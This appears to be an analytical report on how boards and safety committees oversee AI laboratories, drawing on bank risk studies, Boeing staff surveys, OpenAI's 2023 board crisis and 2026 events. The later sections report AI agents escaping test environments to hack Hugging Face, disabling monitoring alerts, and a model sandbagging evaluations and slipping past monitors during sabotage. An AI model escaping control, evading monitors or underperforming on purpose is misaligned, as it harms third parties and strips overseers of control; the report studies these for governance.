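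| An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | An independent member of the safety committee has worked on AI |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average | The safety committee meets more often than those at other laboratories |

Ellul and Yerramilli took the weights from principal component analysis rather than choosing them themselves. The method finds the combination of the six measures that captures as much as possible of the variation between banks. Because banks publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that a risk officer outside that group earned just less than the fifth.

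The study measured a bank's exposure to large losses by its average stock return on the worst 5% of trading days each year, or about 12 days. Bank stocks fell by an average of 4.7% on those days. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with losses on this measure that were about 4.4% smaller the following year, or about 4.1% smaller when each bank was compared with its own record in other years. These differences are modest, but they are in the kind of losses that risk officers are employed to limit.

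Banks whose index scores showed stronger controls in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the financial crisis, with fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller losses on their worst days in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after fuller adjustment for bank size.

Strong controls may have prevented losses, or cautious banks may have had both strong controls and safer loans. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but a bank could become more cautious and strengthen its controls in the same year. Further tests suggest that such changes do not explain the whole result, though the paper describes the two explanations as very difficult to separate.

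In 1994, 40% of the banks had a risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. The officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of the banks. In 69% of the annual observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance. A laboratory's announcement that it has a safety committee may soon be just as uninformative as having a risk officer became. OpenAI's committee would pass the test of relevant experience because of Kolter and Christiano, but Anthropic's probably would not.

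Banks with more experienced directors tended to have weaker internal controls, as if the directors' experience made up for the weak controls. A laboratory could similarly appoint a famous researcher to its board and then neglect the staff who would have to tell the researcher what was going wrong.

Outsiders cannot assume that an accident will lead a laboratory to reform. The banks that suffered most in Russia's 1998 financial crisis did not strengthen their controls more than other banks did, and their controls remained weaker over the next decade. Banks also learn from large falls in their own share prices, but a laboratory's worst mistakes could hurt other people long before they hurt its shareholders, so its executives may have less reason to respond.

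### Boeing's survey of its safety staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to review every new Boeing design fully, so Boeing employees do much of the review for the agency. They are supposed to put safety first, but Boeing pays them and decides their promotions. Safety researchers at an AI laboratory are in a similar position, except that most have no regulator to answer to.

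In November 2016, Boeing surveyed these employees about pressure from managers. About one in three respondents felt "potential undue pressure" over safety approvals, according to Bloomberg's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. *From WSJ*, an online copy of that report, says that more than 500 employees responded and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. The survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, so it does not show how many of the people who approved the 737 MAX felt pressure.

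Boeing's directors might have learned something from these survey figures before the first MAX crash in 2018, but it is unclear whether they ever saw them. Boeing left the results out of the documents it formally gave Congress, which later obtained them from an individual. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) discusses the survey in its chapter on pressure to keep up production. Two senior Boeing officials dismissed the employees' concerns in interviews with congressional staff, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

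More than 80% of respondents also said they were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with excessive pressure. If 29% feared the consequences of reporting, at least 9% both trusted the procedures and feared those consequences. An employee can believe that a hotline works and still expect to lose a promotion for calling it. A company that asks only whether staff trust its procedures will therefore get more favorable results than one that also asks whether they would be afraid to use them.

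The people who did not answer may have been the most frightened, or the least interested. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 employees, 500 reply, and 145 of those (29%) are afraid to report pressure. The true figure for the whole staff could be anywhere from 14.5%, if none of the others is afraid, to 64.5%, if all of them are. Without the response rate, a board cannot tell how far the reported percentage might be from the true one.

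A later survey, which Boeing supported but an independent party carried out, found that many of these employees felt less pressure than before. Broderick's *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees* reports that nearly 25% still feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. The drop from 29% is too small to count as clear progress, especially since the two surveys may have worded the question differently.

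### How aviation law defines interference

Congress responded to the MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act bars supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with employees who do certification work for the FAA. Interference means either blatant behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the employee's work improperly, or giving the employee additional duties that conflict with the certification work.

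The rule on conflicting duties is more useful for laboratories because nobody has to prove what a manager intended. Boeing had warned in its presentation of the 2016 results that "conflict can occur" when employees develop a technical proposal and then have to approve it. A laboratory creates the same conflict when it asks a researcher to help finish a model and also judge whether the model is safe.

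The rule on behaviour would not cover most of what could go wrong in the earlier example of the model that switched off its logging, because the manager did not threaten or harass the researcher. A laboratory that copied the aviation definition would need to expand it to include changes to findings and reassignments that have no good technical reason.

The 2020 act also created an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the certification unit to give managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but the panel found that they could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. A safety committee should therefore find out who sets safety researchers' pay and layoff rankings, because a promise not to retaliate offers much less protection if the head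 of product controls either.

### Expert surveys and ratings of AI companies

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues on what AI laboratories should do. They invited 92 specialists from laboratories, universities and civil society, and the 51 who replied rated how far they agreed with 50 proposed practices. Most respondents supported nearly all of the practices, including a permanent board committee to oversee how the laboratory manages risk.

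The survey measured whether a selected group thought a board committee was a good idea, not whether such committees work. A committee is also easy to support in general, because the disagreements are over details that the survey's short statement did not specify, such as whether the committee can stop a launch and who can dismiss its members.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire to collect evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. A panel of outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. According to the index, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing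 policy.

Publishing the policy deserves some credit, because staff and outsiders can compare it with what happens later. But a reviewer who reads it learns only what OpenAI promises employees who raise concerns, not how the company has treated them. The rating therefore does not help settle, for example, whether OpenAI retaliated against the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026.

Ratings of this kind are better at exposing gaps than at confirming good practice. If a company has no published policy and declines to answer the questionnaire, a low grade puts some pressure on it to explain why. A high grade is weaker evidence, because a company can earn it by writing a good document.

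### A survey that a safety committee could run

A safety committee can ask staff directly. It should hire an outside firm that reports to the committee, and send the survey to everyone who tests, monitors or reviews models. The firm should also contact people who left during the past year, since those with the worst experiences may have gone. The Boeing questions are a good starting point, with some additions for the ways in which a laboratory can lose a finding:

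1. In the past six months, has anyone put improper pressure on you over a safety test, finding or approval?
2. Has anyone asked you to soften, delay or leave out a finding? If so, did they give a technical reason?
3. Have you had to judge the safety of work that you helped to produce?
4. Have you dropped or postponed a safety test because you lacked computing power, or because a manager gave you other work?
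5. When you last saw a summary of your findings for executives or directors, was it accurate and complete?
6. Would you worry about your pay, your role or your job if you reported improper pressure?
7. Do you know how to contact the safety committee without going through your manager?
8. Would you do so if you thought a launch was unsafe?

The researcher in the logging example could have answered no to the first question, because her manager had been polite and his reasons sounded sensible. But if she had seen the line in the briefing that called the problem "fixed", she would have said on question 5 that it was incomplete. The committee could then have asked the firm to invite people who gave that answer to a private conversation.

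Anonymity is difficult in a small team. If one person in a team of six reports improper pressure, the manager may guess who it was. The firm can combine groups with fewer than ten replies and withhold written comments from managers, but it should tell staff that no survey can guarantee anonymity.

For the most sensitive questions, the firm could ask each person to toss a coin privately, answer yes if it lands on heads, and answer truthfully if it lands on tails. Nobody could then be certain what a single yes means. If 60 out of 100 people answer yes, about 50 of them did so because of the coin. The other 10 came from the 50 or so people who answered truthfully, so an estimated 20% of staff have experienced pressure. The method makes the estimate less precise. With 100 people, the coin tosses would typically move it by about nine percentage points in either direction, and with 20 people the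 result would be nearly useless.

The committee should decide in advance what it will do with the answers. Otherwise executives will have time to explain away an awkward result, as the Boeing officials did. The committee might, for example, interview staff privately whenever more than a tenth of them report being asked to change a finding without a technical reason. It should also ask the same questions every six months and compare the answers with records of cancelled tests and edited reports. If staff report less fear while more tests are cancelled, they may have stopped expecting anyone to act on what they say.

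## Cases in which a board's authority over safety was tested

Studies of ordinary companies and surveys of staff cannot show who wins when a laboratory's directors and executives disagree. OpenAI has had one such dispute in public, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within five days. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), formed in 2024, has worked almost entirely in private, even during the security incidents of 2026.

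### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held the other two seats and took no part. The board said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned the same day.

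*OpenAI #16*, thezvi's commentary on a New Yorker investigation, reports that Sutskever prepared the case for removing Altman by collecting about 70 pages of Slack messages on the conduct of Altman and Brockman. He sent them as disappearing messages because he feared Altman, according to the commentary. In October 2025 Sutskever testified under oath for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered the removal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. His timing fits the statistical evidence that boards with close ties to a chief executive seldom dismiss that executive.

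After the board dismissed him, Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco to fight the decision. On a call, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering that he could not change his personality. thezvi notes that Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The two people behind the evidence against Altman both signed within three days of his dismissal. Sutskever, whose file contained the evidence, said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied most of the screenshots in the file.

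Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but they could make the dismissal very damaging to OpenAI. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who followed them. The dismissal also put in doubt a deal in which other investors were about to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion. Employees may have signed the letter demanding Altman's return out of loyalty to him, but many also stood to lose a lot of money.

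Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### What the directors had not heard

Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board had not received the information it needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing. The directors concluded that they could no longer trust Altman and so could not do their job. She also said that she had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter.

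Taylor and Summers answered this complaint in The Economist in May 2024, writing that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the release reckless, but it does not address Toner's complaint about not being informed, because a director who learns of a launch from Twitter has had no chance to judge whether it is minor.

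Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before a joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI staff had approved it. In her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that nobody told OpenAI's directors about this during a six-hour meeting, and that one of them then learned of it from an employee in the hallway. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the records and found that it had approved only one.

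The board made both discoveries without relying on management. In one case an employee decided to speak to a director, and in the other a director asked to see the original documents. If the employee had not run into the director in a hallway, the board might never have learned what happened in India.

### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how companies and governments can make their promises credible. It praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude and linked ChatGPT's release to corner-cutting across the industry. The New York Times reported that Altman complained in an email to colleagues that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight and that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

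Altman then talked to other directors about removing Toner. She said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that he had lied to them to push her out. The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that directors who compared notes believed he had misrepresented their views to one another. A person familiar with Altman's position told the magazine that he had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board.

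OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission, and publishing a paper that praised a more cautious competitor did not obviously breach them, though a chief executive can reasonably object when a director criticises the company in public during an investigation. The alleged misrepresentation is more serious, because a chief executive who can tell each director that the others already agree can remove one without defending the reason to the full board.

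Altman's dismissal in November also depended on Toner's vote. The board had six members, so a majority required all four of the votes for dismissal. If an ally of Altman had replaced her in October, the other three could not have dismissed him.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the work. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

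The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. They ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as causes. They also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond.

Sutskever's testimony supports the criticism of the process. He called it rushed and the board inexperienced. He had relied on Murati's material without checking some of it with the people it described. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

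Toner says the directors could not get the information they needed to oversee the company, and a board without that information cannot oversee safety either. She does not claim that they voted over a particular dangerous product, so the finding about safety does not necessarily contradict her account. After the review, Toner and McCauley said they had told the lawyers that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". OpenAI's summary leaves out the evidence on that point, so readers cannot tell whether the lawyers disbelieved Toner and McCauley or believed them but still thought dismissal was unnecessary.

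Toner said in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). But WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Both can be true, because a director could have expected a painful week without expecting nine in ten employees to threaten to leave.

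### Why a board with full legal power lost

Nobody successfully disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman. The board lost because it could not stop the employees OpenAI depended on from leaving. Microsoft had computing power, money and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so staff could have continued much of their work there and left the directors in control of a company with few employees.

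The OpenAI directors' remaining threat was to let the company collapse. Sutskever testified that when executives warned of this, Toner replied to the effect that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That may have been true in principle, but in November 2023 the researchers would have moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board had any say over them. Carrying out the threat would therefore have ended the oversight the directors were trying to protect.

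The board also asked employees to accept a grave decision on trust. It published no evidence, partly because much of what it had came from colleagues who were afraid of Altman. Murati, whom it appointed interim chief executive, soon wanted him back. A board that plans to overrule a popular chief executive needs a successor who will stay and evidence it can show staff without exposing its sources.

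A board needs less support to delay a product than to dismiss the chief executive. A delay leaves executives in their jobs, so employees have no departing leader to follow. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition on pacing AI development, so a committee that held back a dangerous model might have some employees' support. A long delay could still threaten the value of employees' shares, as the dismissal did in 2023.

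According to Infobae, Toner believes that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, "we are in pretty bad shape", so more people with different perspectives should take part. The SSC is OpenAI's main attempt to bring in such perspectives on safety.

### The committee's record up to May 2026

The first model OpenAI is known to have put before the SSC was o1. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the criteria for deciding whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on 12 September, three days before the board resolution that rebuilt the committee. If the review came before that release, Altman was still a member of the committee, and it could only make recommendations. The case therefore shows that the committee saw the evidence, but is weak evidence of the committee's authority.

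In November 2025, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told O'Brien that the agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He would not say whether it had ever used those powers to stop or change a release. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode said at the time that nobody yet knew whether the commitments would be a big deal or "just be the words on paper".

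Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had requested two delays, which are the best public evidence that it has used its power. If executives had set a launch date and wanted to keep it, the committee changed the outcome. But if their own staff had already found a problem and the launch was slipping anyway, the request may have only recorded a decision that executives had made, and a committee that always agreed with management could have made the same request.

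### The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an environment for testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its models' part in it on 21 July. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour.

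OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps in detail and says they caused great cost and delay to research. It attributes all of them to "we" and does not mention the SSC or the board.

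A pause that costs the company money is good evidence that someone there took the danger seriously, but it shows little about the committee. Executives had strong reasons of their own to act after their models had attacked another company. The committee's power may not extend to training, and it could have advised the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

The period before the attack would test the committee better. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, so some training and test runs in which models used tools went unmonitored. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the researchers had raised this before July and a manager did not pass the warning on, the committee lacked information, like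 the board of Blue Bell Creameries before the listeria outbreak. If the warning reached the committee and the monitoring did not change, the committee either agreed with management or failed to persuade it.

California's lawsuit of November 2026 similarly alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped from testing, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state also says that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. A director would want to know which number the SSC had received, and when.

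### A rule that a committee could check

In August, OpenAI described a new procedure for stopping dangerous activity. Software monitors the models' actions and reasoning, and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes of detection. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

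The rule gives staff the power to stop a run, which is sensible because no committee of part-time directors could meet in half an hour. The committee's job is to check whether staff follow the rule. On 20 September, during a training run, an agent allegedly escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

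If that is right and the rule applied to this alarm, the response took at least twice as long as the rule allows. The committee could ask when the alert went out, who received it and when each of them acted. It could also ask whether anyone had wanted to stop the run earlier and met resistance. It could then tell whether the delay came from a technical failure, such as a message that never arrived, or from pressure to keep an expensive run going.

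A later disclosure makes such checks more urgent. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is close to the earlier hypothetical of the model that switched off its logging.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It stressed that the assessment was preliminary and paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available, because he did not think keeping powerful models for "a chosen few" was a good strategy (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI flags possible critical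 cybersecurity risk in upcoming model*, 2026).

The chief executive had therefore publicly stated the outcome he wanted before his staff had finished the evaluation. He was free to do so, and the committee could still have refused to approve the launch later in August. But a refusal would have contradicted him on a matter he had already announced to customers and investors.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its danger thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and executives make the decision under the SSC's oversight. OpenAI's announcement again used only "we", so it does not show whether the Safety Advisory Group and the executives agreed or what the SSC did.

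The company released Astra two days later. A TechCrunch article, which Ammon News republished as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), states that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. The article describes the committee's general power and does not establish that its members met, voted or asked for changes in this case. OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for Kolter's view, and Kolter had still not commented publicly on the summer's incidents.

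A committee that examined Astra's launch closely would have had plenty to discuss. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These are large improvements, but 8.5% of the attempts still got past Astra's own training, so stopping them depended on other safeguards.

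Astra did worse than the earlier model, Sol, on monitorability, which is how far people or software can follow a model's reasoning and detect misbehaviour from it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI argued that these results came mainly from tests that included this instruction, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

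Sensible people could disagree about whether to release such a model. It appeared to behave better, but people were less likely to notice if it misbehaved. A safety committee exists for decisions like this, where no single test gives the answer and executives have a commercial reason to prefer one reading of the evidence. Outsiders would have learned more about the committee's independence from a sentence on how its members had weighed the two findings than from a general statement of its powers.

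Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model's safety. According to the change log, the new version explains how the test with tempting targets relates to Astra's training, and adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The relationship to training matters because a perfect score means less if the model has trained on something similar. A director with technical staff could have asked about this before the launch, and one may have done so.

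The one sign of direct contact between researchers and directors comes from Korbak and colleagues, who write that one of them, Mikita Balesni, discussed his work on preserving monitorability across the industry with board members and senior executives. This is the account of a researcher whom OpenAI had just dismissed, and it names no directors. If it is accurate, at least some directors could hear about falling monitorability from someone who studied it.

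### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused the model's testing and training because of safety concerns. Toner called this a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She understood OpenAI to be saying that it had thought it was ready but was no longer so sure. She also doubted whether competing companies could be trusted to weigh the risks as the public would want.

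OpenAI presented the delay as the company's decision and did not say who first proposed it. Paul Christiano had joined the SSC less than three weeks earlier and may have argued for it, but the alleged escape of 20 September had given executives a good reason to stop without his urging.

Executives also chose to put more staff on security. Brockman, who had returned with Altman in 2023, said the company moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. If managers do this without prompting, a committee has less need to use its veto. Oversight is meant for cases in which managers would not act on their own, and the events of 2026 do not show what the committee would do in such a case.

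The table lists the main decisions of 2026, who made them according to public accounts, and whether each clearly falls within the SSC's power to halt a release.

| Date | Decision | Attributed to | Clearly within the SSC's power over releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Stop risky model use in research clusters | The company | No |
| July and August | Pause some training for two weeks | The company | No |
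| 7 August | Pause Astra work that falls short of new security rules | The company | No |
| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | The company | No |
| 1 September | Judge Astra's safeguards good enough for release | The company | Yes |
| 3 September | Release Astra | The company; TechCrunch says the SSC has the final say on releases | Yes |
| Late September | Pause training and testing again | The company | No |
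| Late September | Delay GPT-6.1 Astra | The company | Yes |

None of these accounts credits the SSC with a particular decision, though "the company" could include the committee, since a business often announces its directors' decisions as its own.

### How much a record without a veto can show

A visible veto that executives obey proves that a committee has authority. OpenAI's board visibly used its power when it dismissed Altman, and the reversal of that decision showed the limits of that power. A record with no known veto is much harder to interpret, because executives may fear a strong committee and fix problems before it meets, or a weak committee may approve whatever it receives.

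A record of launches without a veto only slowly becomes evidence that a committee is weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong committee would block one launch in ten, a weak one would block none, and an observer initially thinks each kind is equally likely. After five launches without a veto, the observer should think there is about a 37% chance that the committee is strong. After 20, the chance falls to about 11%. But if executives prepare so well that even a strong committee would block only one launch in 50, the chance after 20 launches is still about 40%.

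The calculation also assumes that the observer would hear of a veto, but a confidential delay could look like an ordinary schedule change. If vetoes can be hidden this way, outsiders learn almost nothing from seeing none, however many launches they count. When he joined the committee, Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has given the public little to judge by that standard.

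A few facts about each major launch would help to tell a strong committee from a weak one:

1. The date on which the committee first heard of the main risk, and the launch date planned at that time.
2. What management recommended, and what the committee decided.
3. Any conditions that the committee set, and whether the company met them before the launch.
4. Whether the committee got evidence from anyone besides management.

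An entry might read: "Directors heard of the monitoring problem 40 days before the planned launch. Management recommended release. The committee required another test, and the launch moved by 12 days." Such an entry reveals nothing about the model's design, and OpenAI could publish it a few months after each launch, when it would be of little use to a competitor. Similar entries for training decisions would show whether the committee hears of a dangerous model only after staff have worked with it for weeks.

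Even if OpenAI does not publish such facts, some may come out in court. California's suit names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, so the state could request records of what the Foundation's directors knew. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. NPR reports that it also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Sworn testimony revealed the committee's two requests for delay, and the state's suit may also bring out the committee's minutes from July to September 2026.

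## Cases of alleged interference with safety researchers, and how to judge them

A safety committee depends on researchers who will report bad news, so how the company treats them affects the committee's work. OpenAI has had three well-known disputes over its treatment of safety researchers since 2023, one about computing power and two about dismissals. In both dismissals, the company says the researchers mishandled information, while the researchers say the company punished them for their safety work. California's courts often have to decide between such accounts, and a board can use their method.

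### How California law tests for retaliation

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids an employer from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It applies even if making such reports is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety researchers because companies pay them to find problems.

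Under Section 1102.6, the employee must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This means showing that its claim is highly probable, a stricter standard than the employee's.

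Suppose an engineer reports a breach in March, sends a confidential file to his private email account in April, and loses his job in May. He shows that his manager complained about the report while arguing for the dismissal. If the jury thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed him for the file alone, the company loses, because it must show that this was highly probable. The company retaliated against him even though he had broken a rule.

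The California Supreme Court confirmed this order of proof in Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022). Wallen Lawson, an employee of the paint maker PPG, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. The trial court required him to prove that this reason was a pretext hiding the real one, but the Supreme Court held that he did not have to.

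Directors who ask only whether a researcher broke a rule could miss retaliation, because a company that wants to get rid of someone can often find a rule they broke, especially if its confidentiality rules are broad and its staff are busy.

### What SB 53 adds

Section 1102.5 protects reports of illegal conduct, but a laboratory can take serious risks without breaking any law. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes an open letter in which more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for better protection. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

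SB 53, the California law that also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, partly closes this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of SB 53 or, even if the company has broken no law, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law lists the ways this could happen, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control.

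The law protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, to anyone with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can deal with the problem. The order of proof is the same as in section 1102.6. A salesperson who overhears a worrying conversation lacks this extra protection and has to rely on the older law.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and share reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing.

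This gives directors information that managers cannot simply leave out of a briefing, but the information can arrive late. In the earlier example of the model that switched off its logging, the launch was six weeks away, so a quarterly report could have reached the board after customers had the model. The researcher might also have doubted that 118 cases of missing logs pointed to a danger on the scale the law describes. A laboratory can go further than the law by accepting any serious safety concern and sending it to the safety committee the same day.

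At OpenAI, the quarterly reports go to the company's directors, who include three members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Zico Kolter should see them too, because he receives what those directors regularly receive. No public document gives Paul Christiano the same right.

Neither law lists a nonprofit evaluator or a journalist among the people who can receive a protected report. A researcher who takes a warning to METR instead of the attorney general may therefore have no protection for that conversation. This limits the claims that the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 could make in court. A board should still look at such cases, because a company can interfere with safety work without breaking employment law.

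### Five questions for a board

A board needs to know whether a researcher's safety work contributed to the decision, and whether the company would have treated a less troublesome employee the same way. Five questions help establish this.

Directors will learn more from dated records of when leadership first considered acting against a researcher than from how soon a dismissal followed a warning. A dismissal soon after a warning is suspicious, and since 2024 California has presumed retaliation in some labour cases when an employer acts within 90 days of the protected conduct, although the employer can rebut this. But an active safety researcher may raise a concern every week, in which case any dismissal would closely follow one. If the records show that the security team opened its investigation before the researcher gave the warning, the warning did not cause the investigation, though it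 may still have affected the punishment.

Directors should ask whether the rule was clear and whether the researcher knew it. Managers sometimes tolerate a practice for years and then dismiss one person for it. Even if the written rule supports the managers, directors should ask why they began to enforce it with that person.

To judge whether a researcher was dismissed for criticising the company, directors can check what happened to others who broke the same rule. Suppose ten employees used a forbidden messaging app to talk to outside researchers, and the company dismissed only the three who had criticised its safety record. If the breaches were equally serious and the criticism played no part, the chance that those three would be the ones dismissed is 1 in 120. But the critics may have talked to outsiders more often or about more sensitive subjects, so directors also have to compare what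 each person did.

**Did the company tell the researcher the charge and give them a chance to answer it?** An innocent explanation may be easy to check if the company hears it before deciding. Putting the charge in writing also makes it harder for the company to change its reason later. Courts often treat such a change as a sign of pretext.

The credibility of an investigation depends partly on who conducted it and who they reported to. An honest investigator can still produce a one-sided file if an executive the researcher had criticised decides what to investigate.

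### The computing power promised to the Superalignment team

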